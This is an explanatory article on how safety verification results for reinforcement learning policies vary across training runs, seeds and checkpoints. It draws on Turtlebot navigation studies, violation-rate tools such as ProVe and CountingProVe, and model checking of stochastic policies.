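# How safety verification results vary between reinforcement learning runs

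## What a safety check reports and where chance enters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent receives information about its surroundings, takes an action and gets a numerical reward that depends on the result. Training gradually changes the agent to increase its total reward. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, list robot control, driving and medical treatment among its uses. In such fields, good average performance is not enough. People who put a robot in a warehouse, for example, want to know that it will not run into anyone. Safety verification checks this by proof, by calculating a probability exactly or by statistics on simulated attempts.

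The result of a safety check can change for reasons that have little to do with the agent's design. Training the same agent twice, with the same program and task but different random numbers, may produce one copy that passes and another that fails. How much confidence a pass justifies depends on which sources of chance the check covered.

The example here is the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot studied in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022). It must drive to a target through an arena without a map. Seven laser range sensors (lidar), 30 degrees apart, measure the distance to the nearest obstacle, up to one metre. These readings, with the angle and distance to the target, are the nine inputs of a neural network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons each. Its three outputs correspond to moving forward, turning left and turning right. The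 network is the robot's policy, the rule by which a trained agent chooses actions from what it observes. The reward at each step is three times the distance gained towards the target, minus 0.001, with an extra 1 for arriving and −1 for hitting an obstacle. The formula therefore penalises collisions but does not forbid them.

A training run is one complete execution of the learning algorithm. It starts with random network weights, goes through many episodes (single attempts at the task) and produces one final policy. The seed is the number that initializes the random number generators, and a checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved during training. Amir and colleagues used 52 seeds for each of three learning algorithms and kept five checkpoints per seed, for a total of 780 policies.

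### From a policy to a probability

Defining the probability of a collision requires a model of the robot's environment, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for where an episode starts, a reward, and transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), which give the chance that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, which is separate from the MDP. A policy is deterministic if it gives one action for each state, and stochastic if it gives each action a probability π(a|s).

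Once a fixed policy makes all the choices, only probabilities remain, and the result is the induced Markov chain. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, compute its transitions as a weighted sum over the actions:

P_π(s, s′) = Σ_a π(a|s) · P(s, a, s′)

In their example, an action leads from the first state to the second with probability 0.2, and the policy takes that action with probability 0.3. The chain therefore makes this transition with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

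Suppose the robot faces an obstacle slightly off to one side, so that moving forward hits it one time in five and turning is harmless. The policy moves forward with probability 0.3, and each time the robot avoids a collision, it faces another obstacle of the same kind. Landers and Doryab define the probability of a failure within k steps recursively. It is 1 if the state is already a failure, and 0 if the state is safe and no steps remain. Otherwise, it is the average of the failure probabilities of all possible next states with k − 1 steps left, weighted by how likely each state is. The robot's probability of failure is therefore 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 within one step, 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.116 within two, and 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.116 = 0.169 within three.

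Programs called probabilistic model checkers do the same on a large scale. Gross and Spieker used one on chains of up to about 41,000 states. Their method works for a network of any size, but the states and actions must be discrete and the policy must have no memory.

Some notation makes the rest shorter. Let θ stand for the weights of a trained network, so that each θ is one policy. The violation probability of that policy is

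q(θ) = Pr[an episode breaks the property | the policy is θ]

and the verdict is yes if q(θ) ≤ p, for a threshold p that somebody has chosen beforehand. The probability runs over everything random within an episode: the starting state, the actions the policy draws and the transitions of the environment. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take their expectations over the same three things.

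In the example, q(θ) = 0.169 for three steps. A robot that always drove forward and had a 6% chance of hitting an obstacle at each step would have the same q(θ). The value combines chance in the actions with chance in the environment, and it doesn't show how much each contributes. However, q(θ) is conditional on a fixed θ, so it gives no information about the policy that another training run would have produced.

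### Three kinds of property

A safety check needs a precise statement of what the agent must not do. These statements come in three forms that are easy to confuse.

**No input in this region produces the forbidden action.** For example, the robot's network must not choose "forward" when there is an obstacle straight ahead and a free direction to turn to, whatever the other readings are. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes such a property by a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs. The policy violates the property if even one input in X leads to an output in Y. The property involves no probabilities, and the verifier needs only the network, not a model of the arena.

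A policy fails this kind of yes-or-no check if the network breaks the property at even one point in the region. Some tools therefore also compute a violation rate, the share of the region on which the network breaks the property. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes one that splits the region into smaller and smaller pieces until the answer on each piece is clear. Verifiers of this kind often return "SAT" or "UNSAT", but papers differ on what these terms mean. Amir and colleagues use SAT when the tool has found an input that breaks the property, while Mazouni and colleagues use it when the property holds.

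**The probability of collision within k steps is at most p.** This statement concerns the policy and its environment together. A policy can pass the one-step check and still crash because, as Marzari and colleagues point out, small errors add up over a long episode. It can also fail the one-step check on a combination of readings that never occurs in the arena. Checking the probability of collision is more realistic, but it requires a model or a simulator and a lot of computing. Landers and Doryab note that, for a proof tool, t successive decisions by a network of n nodes are like one decision by a network of t·n nodes, which raises the worst-case work from 2ⁿ to 2^(t·n).

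**The average safety cost is at most c.** Each step has a cost, say 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, and the property limits the expected total cost per episode. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this one of the most popular formulations. They say it is popular because the cost adds up just as the reward does, so training algorithms can handle the two together.

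Average cost can rank policies differently from collision probability. Suppose one robot touches a wall in 1 episode out of 100 but scrapes along it for 50 steps, while another touches the wall for a single step in 4 episodes out of 10. The first has a collision probability of 0.01 and an average cost of 0.5. For the second, both values are 0.4. An average cost limit of c = 0.45 rejects the first robot and accepts the second, while a collision probability limit of p = 0.05 accepts the first and rejects the second.

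There is a bridge in one direction. Wachi and colleagues give the inequality

Pr[the episode reaches an unsafe state] ≤ E[number of steps in unsafe states]

so an average cost of at most 0.01 does guarantee a probability of at most 0.01. But this holds for a plain count, and training algorithms often discount, which means that they multiply the cost at step h by γ^h for some γ a little below 1. With γ = 0.99 a collision at step 200 counts for only 0.13. If all collisions came that late and ended the episode, a discounted cost of 0.05 would go with a collision probability of 0.37. Mestres and colleagues observe that a suitable choice of cost can make the average constraint imply the probabilistic one, though the two are still not equivalent. A report that a policy "satisfies its safety constraint" means little until one knows which constraint it was.

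### Four places where chance enters

Chance first enters during training, from several sources at once. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these sources separately for an agent that learned the video game Breakout. When they fixed every source of randomness, five training runs came out identical. They then let one source vary at a time. When only the initial weights differed, the standard deviation of the final scores was 44% of their mean. It was 17% when only the random exploratory moves differed and 7% when only the order of the training data did. Tiny arithmetic differences in the graphics processor alone gave 12%. They explain that a small difference changes an action, which changes what the agent experiences next and therefore what it learns.

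With five runs per group the percentages are rough, and they are based on game scores, which may not vary the way safety verdicts do. They also don't mean that initial weights are the thing to control. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) tested pairs of runs that shared only their initial weights and first experience, and found very little correlation within pairs. Any single source of randomness is enough to make runs diverge, so fixing one does little while the others still vary. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares this to nature and nurture, and shows the learning curves of artificial agents beside those of ten rats in a water maze.

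A seed doesn't fully determine a run either. Nagarajan and colleagues ran their deterministic program on two machines with different graphics processors, operating systems and software libraries, and got two different learning curves.

When training ends the weights are fixed, but a stochastic policy still draws its actions at random, so the robot may turn at an obstacle one time and drive at it the next. Mazouni and colleagues describe agents that always take the most probable action, which removes this randomness but makes a different agent. The example robot moves forward with probability 0.3, so its most-probable-action version would always turn, and q(θ) would drop from 0.169 to 0. Checking that version gives no assurance about a robot that still draws its actions at random.

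The environment is also a source of randomness. *Beyond Expected Return* (2023) distinguishes, among others, random starting states, random dynamics, and noise in the agent's observations and actions. For the Turtlebot, these might be a different starting place in the arena, a slipping wheel, a lidar reading that is off by a centimetre and a motor that turns too far. A model that leaves them out still yields a q(θ), but for an environment with less randomness than the one the robot will drive in.

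The last source of variation is the check itself. q(θ) is fixed for a given policy and environment model, but a check may still miss its value. If q(θ) = 0.006, about 55% of tests that simulate 100 episodes will show no collisions. Statistical model checking, which estimates the probability from simulated episodes, therefore reports an error and a confidence with its estimate. For proof tools, Landers and Doryab distinguish soundness (whatever the tool proves is true) from completeness (the tool always reaches a definite answer). The faster tools are sound but not complete, so they may leave a safe policy undecided when a tighter approximation might settle it.

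### Safe policies and safe training methods

Before a training run starts, θ is itself random. Training draws one policy from those the method could produce, and q(θ) varies with the draw.

Suppose a method yields one of two policies for the example robot: θ₁ with probability 0.9 and θ₂ with probability 0.1. At an obstacle, θ₁ moves forward with probability 0.01 and θ₂ with probability 0.3. Obstacles still appear with probability 0.2, so θ₁ collides with probability 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 per step. Over three steps, the collision probabilities are q(θ₁) ≈ 0.006 and q(θ₂) ≈ 0.169. The threshold is p = 0.01.

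Suppose an engineer trains once, obtains θ₁, has its collision probability calculated exactly and correctly reports that the policy is safe. A million more episodes with θ₁ would confirm this, but they would provide no evidence that training can also produce θ₂. The result does not support the broader claim that the training method yields safe policies, because one in ten users who repeat the training will get θ₂, which collides about 28 times as often as θ₁.

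Two numbers describe the training method rather than a single policy. One is the share of training runs whose policy passes, G = Pr[q(θ) ≤ p], where the probability is over training runs. Here G = 0.9. The other is the average violation probability over runs, E[q(θ)] = 0.9 × 0.006 + 0.1 × 0.169 = 0.022. This average is above the threshold even though nine runs in ten pass. A second method whose runs all gave policies with q(θ) = 0.022 would have the same average but G = 0. A single collision rate from the pooled episodes of many runs doesn't distinguish the two methods, but a buyer who checked each policy and rejected those that failed could still use most of the first method's policies and none of the second's.

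*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) measures the spread in performance across training runs separately from the spread across repeated episodes of one fixed policy. For each, it also measures the average over the worst cases, which is more relevant to safety than the spread alone.

The claim about the policy is enough if the robot ships with exactly the weights that were checked, even if the training method gives erratic results. The claim about the method is needed when the company retrains the robot for a new building, or when a paper recommends the algorithm to others. Safety costs do vary between repeated runs. In *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), reruns with identical settings diverged in cost as well as in return.

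Researchers often have evidence only for the narrower claim. *SoK* (2026), a review of 66 papers on reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, found 38 that did not discuss repeated training runs and 6 that only partly considered variation between runs. The remaining 22 trained several policies and analysed the differences. The count covers one field and concerns performance in general, so it can't show how often a formal safety verdict is based on a single run.

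## Checking every input across hundreds of trained policies

A one-step check determines whether any input in a region leads a policy to choose the forbidden action. It covers all those inputs at once and needs no simulated episodes, so researchers can train many policies for one task, run the same check on each and count how often the result changes.

### How a verification query works

The verifier takes a network N, a precondition P and a postcondition Q. P describes the inputs of interest. Q describes the unwanted outputs, so it is the negation of the safety requirement. The verifier searches for an input x that makes both P(x) and Q(N(x)) true. If it finds one, the policy violates the safety requirement, and the verifier returns SAT, short for "satisfiable", with x as a counterexample. If it proves that no such input exists, it returns UNSAT.

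Amir and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs, a and b. It first computes two weighted sums:

h₁ = 2a + 5b + 1 and h₂ = −4a + b − 2

Each sum passes through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The output is 2·ReLU(h₁) − ReLU(h₂). For the input (2, 3), the sums are 20 and −7, so the output is 40.

Suppose the output must always stay below 7. P then allows every input, and Q is "the output is at least 7". The verifier returns SAT with a counterexample such as (0, 2), where h₁ = 11, h₂ = 0 and the output is 22.

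Suppose that P only allows values of a and b between 0 and 0.3. Then h₁ is at most 0.6 + 1.5 + 1 = 3.1. The other sum, h₂, is at most 0.3 − 2 = −1.7, so its ReLU always gives zero. The output therefore can't exceed 6.2, and the verdict is UNSAT. This arithmetic covers all of the infinitely many inputs that P allows, which testing inputs one at a time could never do.

Larger networks rarely allow such a short proof. Each ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. For any combination of these modes, the network is a linear formula, which standard optimization methods handle easily, but the number of combinations doubles with every ReLU. The toy network has four combinations, while the Turtlebot's network, with 32 hidden neurons, has more than four billion. Marabou, the verifier used in the Turtlebot study, rules out large groups of combinations at once. It is sound and complete,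 so with enough time and memory it always gives the correct answer.

### Six properties of a robot without a map

Amir and colleagues checked three collision properties. For a forward collision, P holds when the central lidar reading is between 0.135 and 0.185 metres and the other six are at least 0.2 metres, which leaves the robot room to turn. The target may lie in any direction. Q holds when the network's output for "forward" is higher than its outputs for both turns. A robot that drives forward in this position hits the obstacle within two steps. The left and right collision properties are the same, except that the obstacle appears on the sensor 30 degrees to the left or right of the centre.

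The other three properties concern loops in which the robot turns in place, hitting nothing but never reaching its destination. The policies in this study are deterministic, so a robot that returns to exactly the same situation will repeat the same moves forever. In an alternating loop, it keeps turning right, then left. In a left or right cycle, it makes twelve 30-degree turns in the same direction and ends up where it began.

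To find a loop, the verifier has to consider two or twelve decisions in a row, without a map that would tell it what the robot sees next. Amir and colleagues got around this by making the angle between neighbouring sensors equal to the turning angle. If the seven readings from left to right are

l₁, l₂, l₃, l₄, l₅, l₆, l₇

and the robot turns right, the next readings are

l₂, l₃, l₄, l₅, l₆, l₇, l₈

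and only l₈ is new. The distance to the target stays the same, and the angle to it shifts by a twelfth of a circle. They call this a sliding window. A query about a full cycle contains twelve copies of the network, which these equations link together. Without the links there would be 84 independent lidar readings, although a robot that turns on the spot in steps of 30 degrees only ever looks in twelve directions. The links also exclude impossible sequences, such as an obstacle that vanishes between two steps. The method suits turns on the spot. Once the robot drives forward, its next readings depend on the shapes of the obstacles, which nobody has told the verifier.

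### What the 4,680 queries found

The policies came from three training algorithms. Double Deep Q-Network (DDQN) learns a score for each action in each situation, and its policy takes the action with the highest score. Reinforce adjusts the policy directly, towards actions that earned more reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) also adjusts the policy directly, but limits how much each update can change it. Amir and colleagues kept only policies that reached the target in at least 96% of training episodes. This left 260 policies per algorithm, or 780 in total. Checking six properties of each policy took 4,680 queries, each with a time limit of 12 hours.

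Each cell below gives the number of policies that violated the property, the number that satisfied it and the number without a verdict.

| Property | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left collision | 259 / 1 / 0 | 255 / 5 / 0 | 196 / 64 / 0 |
| Forward collision | 248 / 12 / 0 | 254 / 6 / 0 | 197 / 63 / 0 |
| Right collision | 258 / 2 / 0 | 252 / 8 / 0 | 207 / 53 / 0 |
| Alternating loop | 260 / 0 / 0 | 145 / 115 / 0 | 214 / 45 / 1 |
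| Left cycle | 56 / 77 / 127 | 5 / 185 / 70 | 26 / 198 / 36 |
| Right cycle | 56 / 61 / 143 | 120 / 97 / 43 | 30 / 198 / 32 |

Of the 780 policies, 752 violated at least one collision property: all 260 from DDQN, 256 from Reinforce and 236 from PPO. Only two policies, both from PPO, passed all six checks. Even those two behave differently when an obstacle is straight ahead. One may drive forward when the obstacle is slightly more than 0.42 metres away, while the other never does so from closer than 0.88 metres.

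A success rate of 96% was therefore almost no evidence that a policy would pass. Verdicts also differed between policies trained with the same algorithm, most visibly with PPO. About one in four PPO policies passed the forward collision check, compared with about one in 22 DDQN policies.

These shares estimate G, the share of training runs whose policy passes, but less precisely than 260 policies would suggest, because each algorithm had only 52 runs and checkpoints of the same run tend to resemble each other. The published totals pool seeds and checkpoints, so they don't show how much of the variation arose between runs and how much within them. The verifier counted a violation only if the forbidden action won by a margin, which Amir and colleagues set separately for each algorithm. A pass (UNSAT) therefore rules out clear violations but not narrow ones.

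The time limit stopped 9.6% of all queries before they returned a verdict, all of them about twelve-step cycles. For DDQN, 270 of 520 cycle queries ended this way. Amir and colleagues leave out these unanswered queries when they report that 44.8% of DDQN's verdicts on cycles were violations, compared with 30.7% for Reinforce and 12.4% for PPO. DDQN's share would be 22% if every unanswered query were a pass and 73% if every one were a violation. The same calculation for PPO gives a range from 11% to 24%. PPO is probably better than DDQN on these properties, but the verdicts don't prove it because the two ranges overlap slightly.

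Amir and colleagues tested whether a search that needs less computation than verification would find the same violations. They used a gradient attack, which starts from one input and repeatedly nudges it in the direction that favours the forbidden action. Starting at the centre of each region and taking 40 steps, the attack found 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations that the verifier had found. It found nothing in the other 919 cases, although the policy did violate the property in 705 of them.

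The attack also distorted the comparison between algorithms. It found 671 violations for Reinforce but only 405 for DDQN, which makes DDQN look much safer, while the verifier found 761 and 765 respectively. More starting points would probably have narrowed the gap, but a failed attack still wouldn't prove that a policy is safe. If the attack succeeds on one run's policy and fails on another's, the two policies may be equally unsafe, with the search having missed a violation in the second.

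### Properties that a policy learns and then loses

Amir and colleagues used the five checkpoints per seed to look for runs in which an earlier checkpoint satisfied one of the two cycle properties and a later one violated it. They found 21 such cases for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and 1 for PPO, with 52 runs per algorithm. All the checkpoints involved had passed the 96% success-rate threshold, so the success rate did not reveal these violations.

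They consider this unsurprising, since PPO is designed mainly to limit how much the policy changes from one update to the next. The number of violations alone doesn't explain the ranking. Reinforce had slightly more cycle violations than DDQN (125 against 112) but half as many losses. Of the Reinforce violations, 96% were right cycles, so the failure seems more stable than intermittent. The loss counts are also minimums, because a loss can be detected only if the verifier reached a verdict on both checkpoints, and DDQN had the most missing verdicts.

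A company that verifies a policy and then trains it a little longer to improve its performance therefore has to verify it again.

### From one bad input to the share of bad inputs

A SAT verdict proves that a policy fails on at least one input, but some of the 752 policies may fail only on sensor readings that don't occur in a real arena.

Amir and colleagues answered part of this objection with tests on a physical Turtlebot. The robot's behaviour confirmed that policies the verifier had flagged were flawed, so the counterexamples are not just artefacts of the encoding. But the study doesn't report the number of trials or a failure rate, and a trial that starts from a known bad position can only show that a failure is possible. Failures seem to be uncommon, at least in the training arena, because a policy that reaches its target in 96% of episodes can collide in at most 4% of them.

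The second problem, which matters more for comparing runs, is that pass/fail verdicts can hide differences between policies. If all 260 DDQN policies fail, variation between runs appears to be zero, even though one policy may fail on a tiny part of the region and another on half of it. The violation rate distinguishes these policies by measuring the share of the region where each one fails.

Suppose that the toy network's inputs a and b each lie between 0 and 1, and that an output of 7 or more is a violation. Interval analysis carries these ranges through the network. It finds the lowest value of a weighted sum by multiplying each positive weight by its input's lowest value and each negative weight by its input's highest, and it does the reverse for the highest value. So h₂ lies between −4 − 2 = −6 and 1 − 2 = −1, and its ReLU always gives zero. The other sum, h₁, lies between 1 and 8, which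 puts the output between 2 and 16. Since 7 is inside this range, the result is still inconclusive.

The next step is to cut the region into pieces and repeat the calculation on each. Where b is at least 0.5, the output is between 7 and 16, so that whole half violates the property. Where b is at most 0.5, the output is between 2 and 11, so that half is still undecided. Cutting it into four equal parts gives the ranges 2 to 6.5, 4.5 to 9, 4 to 8.5 and 6.5 to 11. The first part is safe and the other three are still undecided. Half of the square is now known to be unsafe and an eighth is known to be safe, so the violation rate is between 50% and 87.5%. Further cuts bring the two bounds together at the true value of 70%.

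Splitting also makes the bounds more accurate. Interval analysis often gives ranges that are too wide because it treats the values in a layer as if they could vary independently, although they depend on the same inputs. *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2021) gives a small example in which the output range is 6 to 56 before a split and 8 to 54 after it.

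A policy takes the action with the highest output. If "forward" ranges from 1 to 5 over a region of inputs and "left" from 3 to 8, even perfect bounds don't show which action the network will take. On a small enough piece of the region, the ranges usually stop overlapping. ProVe, the tool that Corsi and colleagues built on this idea, keeps cutting the undecided pieces down to a chosen precision, such as that of the robot's sensor. The number of pieces can grow exponentially, but a graphics processor can handle many of them at once. On a standard set of aircraft benchmarks, ProVe took 1,163 seconds in total, while an earlier tool, Neurify, took 25,527.

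### What the violation rate says about collisions

The violation rate gives every input in the region equal weight, but a robot encounters some inputs more often than others. Corsi and colleagues show this for CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart must balance a pole. Over 10,000 episodes, the agent rarely encountered the violating inputs. They conclude that the rate is an upper bound on the actual probability of failure.

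This is true only if the policy encounters bad inputs less often than uniform random sampling would. That isn't guaranteed, and a policy that steers towards bad inputs could fail more often. The violation rate also applies to single decisions, and an episode can contain many. If 2% of the inputs near an obstacle lead to a collision and a robot meets 50 obstacles, each time with an independent and uniformly random input, it collides with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64. So the violation rate does not measure q(θ), the probability that an episode breaks the property, and does not generally bound it.

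The violation rate can be useful for ranking policies. Corsi and colleagues compared six networks for aircraft collision avoidance that had all reached the maximum reward. The property was never to turn towards a nearby intruder. They estimated how often each network would collide by comparing its choices with the correct actions in a dataset of dangerous situations. The networks with violation rates of about 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 and 5% had estimated collision rates of 14.21, 9.34, 8.22, 5.04, 3.71 and 0.72% respectively, so both measures ranked them in the same order.

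Corsi and colleagues compared only six networks, which they chose to cover a wide range of violation rates. Rates of 1% and 2% might not predict anything. The comparison included a network that satisfied all 15 standard safety properties for this system but still had an estimated collision rate of 0.56%. A policy can pass every check and still fail in a situation that none of the properties describes.

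### The unsafe share during training and across seeds

In the earlier study *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020) measured how the safe share of the region changes during training. They trained agents with five seeds on each of three tasks: CartPole, navigation with a Turtlebot and reaching for a target with a robot arm.

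At the start of training the safe share was high, because the agents had learned almost nothing and tended to stay near their starting position. It then followed a similar trend to the success rate. Late in training, around epoch 25,000, the safe share in navigation dropped while the success rate stayed high. Corsi and colleagues noticed that the agents were learning shorter paths, which took them closer to obstacles. The robot arm showed a similar drop, but CartPole, the simplest task, did not.

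These results are unproven estimates. To save time, the 2020 method samples points from each piece of the region and uses the highest and lowest outputs as bounds. Sampling usually misses the extremes, so the bounds are too narrow. In one test with 20 points, the true range was 0.0091 wide and the sampled range was 0.0063 wide. Neurify's conservative range was 11 wide. However, the 2021 study, which used ProVe's interval bounds and again trained with several seeds, also found that safety became unstable and then declined late in training, so sampling is unlikely to explain the decline. Both studies plot averages and standard deviations over seeds, mostly smoothed over a hundred episodes, so the plots show the common trend more clearly than the jumps in any single run.

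The most informative figures on differences between individual runs come from Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used the algorithms PPO and TD3 to train a newer Turtlebot with 15 lidar readings and continuous control of its speed. For each policy, they measured the ordinary collision rate and the violation rate, which they call the adversarial rate. They also started the robot near the inputs ProVe had found and measured how often it collided from there. All values are percentages.

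| Algorithm and seed | Ordinary collisions | Violation rate | Collisions near the violating inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, seed 0 | 2 | 1.4 | 23 |
| PPO, seed 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 17 |
| PPO, seed 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 21 |
| PPO, seed 3 | 1 | 2.1 | 20 |
| PPO, seed 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 19 |
| TD3, seed 0 | 2 | 6.5 | 34 |
| TD3, seed 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 12 |
| TD3, seed 2 | 1 | 2.1 | 19 |
| TD3, seed 3 | 1 | 4.5 | 26 |

A yes-or-no check would return SAT for all nine policies. Ordinary testing barely distinguishes them, since their collision rates are 1 or 2%, with uncertainties of up to 1.5 percentage points. But the violation rate varies by a factor of 3.5 among the PPO policies and 6.5 among the TD3 policies.

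The last column suggests that the bad inputs matter, since collisions were roughly ten to twenty times as frequent near them as in ordinary episodes. But for PPO, a higher violation rate didn't mean more collisions near the bad inputs. Seed 0 had the second-lowest violation rate and the most collisions. The violation rate doesn't measure where a policy's bad inputs lie or how often the robot reaches them.

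Corsi and colleagues tested whether different runs share violating inputs by starting four other policies near those of PPO seed 0. The four policies collided in 1 to 3% of cases, no more than usual, compared with 17 to 21% near their own violating inputs. If this holds more widely, a list of counterexamples from one verified policy is a poor test set for the next. However, the test used violating inputs from only one policy, and the Reinforce policies in the earlier Turtlebot study did share a failure, the right cycle. Runs may have the same kind of weakness but differ in the exact inputs that trigger it.

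They also studied a simpler task, in which an agent moves between the cells of a grid and receives slightly noisy information about its position. Here the safety properties cover every possible collision, so a violation rate of zero would prove that the agent never collides. Each policy took about 120,000 actions in testing without colliding. ProVe still found violating inputs for all five seeds, with violation rates from 0.05% to 0.09%. When the agent started near those inputs, it collided in 1.1% to 2.1% of cases.

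The set of bad inputs also changed during training. Over 40 updates of one run, the unsafe share in one cell of the grid fell by about two thirds, while the share in a cell near the opposite corner grew several-fold. So besides losing properties during training, as in the earlier study, a policy can fail the same check at two checkpoints for different inputs. Corsi and colleagues point out that extra training near the known bad inputs may fix those and create new ones elsewhere.

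Variation between runs also makes it harder to compare designs. In the navigation task, networks with two layers of 32 neurons had an average violation rate of 1.69% ± 1.35, while those with four layers of 256 had 2.52% ± 1.58. With four policies in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance. Only the largest networks, with six layers of 256, had a clearly higher rate, at 4.59% ± 0.73. Corsi and colleagues recommend small networks for safety-critical tasks. The grid results support this advice more clearly, because the violation rate rose steadily with size and the spread was small.

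### Counting and estimating unsafe inputs

Computing an exact violation rate takes much more work than getting a yes-or-no verdict. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that can use any complete verifier. For each piece of the input region, the method runs the verifier twice, once to find an input that violates the property and once to find an input that satisfies it. If both exist, it cuts the piece in half and repeats the searches on each half. Otherwise, the piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. For a small network on a grid of 10,201 inputs, the method counted 8,951 violations, or 87.7%.

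This counting problem has been proven #P-complete, so it is among the hardest solution-counting problems. The exact method took between three and four hours on small networks with two inputs. It didn't finish within 24 hours on networks with five, and the Turtlebot's network in the 2022 study has nine inputs.

Their alternative, CountingProVe, gives an interval with a stated confidence. It samples some violating inputs, cuts the region so that about half of them lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining piece is small enough to count its violating inputs exactly. After s cuts, each violating input has a 2⁻ˢ chance of remaining, so multiplying the count by 2ˢ estimates the total correctly on average, though any single estimate may be far off.

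To turn this into a guarantee, the algorithm divides the estimate by 2^β, for a small number β. Its average is then 2^−β times the true rate. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k, so the reduced estimate is above the true rate with probability at most 2^−β. The algorithm repeats the procedure t times and keeps the lowest result, which is too high only if all t results are:

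Pr[lower bound > true violation rate] ≤ 2^(−βt)

With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. Running the same procedure on the safe inputs gives an upper bound. For five-input networks, CountingProVe took about two hours and returned intervals less than five percentage points wide.

Marzari and colleagues suggest using such counts to choose the safest of several networks that all fail the yes-or-no check. Their results show that the networks' rates must be far apart for this to work. One standard property fails for 34 of the 45 networks in an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. For five of these, the main results give intervals such as 0.45 to 5.01% and 2.35 to 5.22%. All five intervals include the range from 2.35 to 3.43%, so they don't determine which network is safest. Intervals this wide also wouldn't separate the PPO policies in the table above, whose rates range from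 0.8 to 2.8%. In the 2024 study, Corsi and colleagues used CountingProVe only for a preliminary estimate and switched to a complete analysis whenever that estimate was below 1%.

More tools have appeared since then. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues lists several that map the unsafe regions of a policy, some exactly and some with a statistical guarantee. Another tool, PT-LiRPA, bounds the probability of an unsafe action under uncertain inputs without assuming a particular kind of noise. The survey describes single-step verification as the most mature part of the field.

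Verification results can depend heavily on the number of steps checked. *VESPA* (2026) concerns a pool of decision-tree policies for CartPole. Decision trees choose an action through a series of comparisons and are easier to verify over many steps than neural networks. The agent receives a reward for every step until it reaches an unsafe state, so the reward covers the safety requirement completely. Six policies had an almost perfect average return, and the verifier proved all six safe for 10 steps but none of them safe for 200.

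A missing proof is weaker evidence than a counterexample, because the verifier overestimates the set of states the cart can reach, and the excess grows with every step. Some of the six may be safer than the result suggests. But if the comparison had stopped at 10 steps, all six would have passed.

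## Agents that choose their actions at random

The verification of all 780 Turtlebot policies assumed that the robot takes the action with the highest output. But two of the three training algorithms, Reinforce and PPO, produce networks that output action probabilities. An agent can draw its action from these probabilities or always take the most probable one. These are different policies, even with the same weights, and they can get opposite verdicts.

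### Why networks output probabilities

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions that don't look best, or it will never discover that some of them are better. Reinforce and PPO explore by drawing actions at random according to probabilities set by the agent's weights. These probabilities also let the agent learn gradually, because a small change in the weights can make an action slightly more likely each time it turns out better than expected. If the agent instead made a fixed choice, a small change in the weights would usually leave that choice the same and occasionally flip it.

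The network's last layer typically gives each action a a score z_a, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

If "left" has a score of 2 and "forward" a score of 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%. Softmax never excludes an action, because an exponential is never zero. With two actions, one has a probability of 0.1% only if its score is 6.9 below the other's.

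After training, the agent no longer needs to explore, so testers often have it always take the most probable action. This makes the agent's choices repeatable, and many verifiers require a policy with one action per state. Verification is also faster, because the verifier has fewer possibilities to follow.

Always taking the most probable action can make an agent safer or more dangerous. The example robot moved forward with probability 0.3, so its most-probable-action version always turned and never crashed. If the probabilities were instead 0.4 for forward and 0.3 for each turn, that version would always drive forward. If each forward move had a one in five chance of hitting the obstacle, it would collide within three steps with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49, compared with 1 − 0.92³ = 0.22 if the robot sampled its actions.

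Sampling actions can also free a robot from the endless loops that Amir and colleagues found. If a robot has a 5% chance at each step of taking an action that gets it out of the loop, the chance that it is still in the loop after 100 steps is 0.6%.

### From a network to a Markov chain

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) connects reinforcement learning software to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. The tool needs a model of the environment that gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. It starts at the initial state, queries the policy network for an action and adds every state that action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. The result is the induced Markov chain, which contains only the states the policy can reach.

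Building only the states that a trained policy reaches can save a lot of work. In a task where a taxi must carry passengers without running out of fuel, the full model has 8,576 states, but the trained policy reaches only 252. In another task, an agent must avoid two moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. The full model has 119 million transitions, and the model checker Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB. The policy's Markov chain has 29 million transitions, and building and checking it took just under an hour. On a 12 × 12 grid, even the chain was too large.

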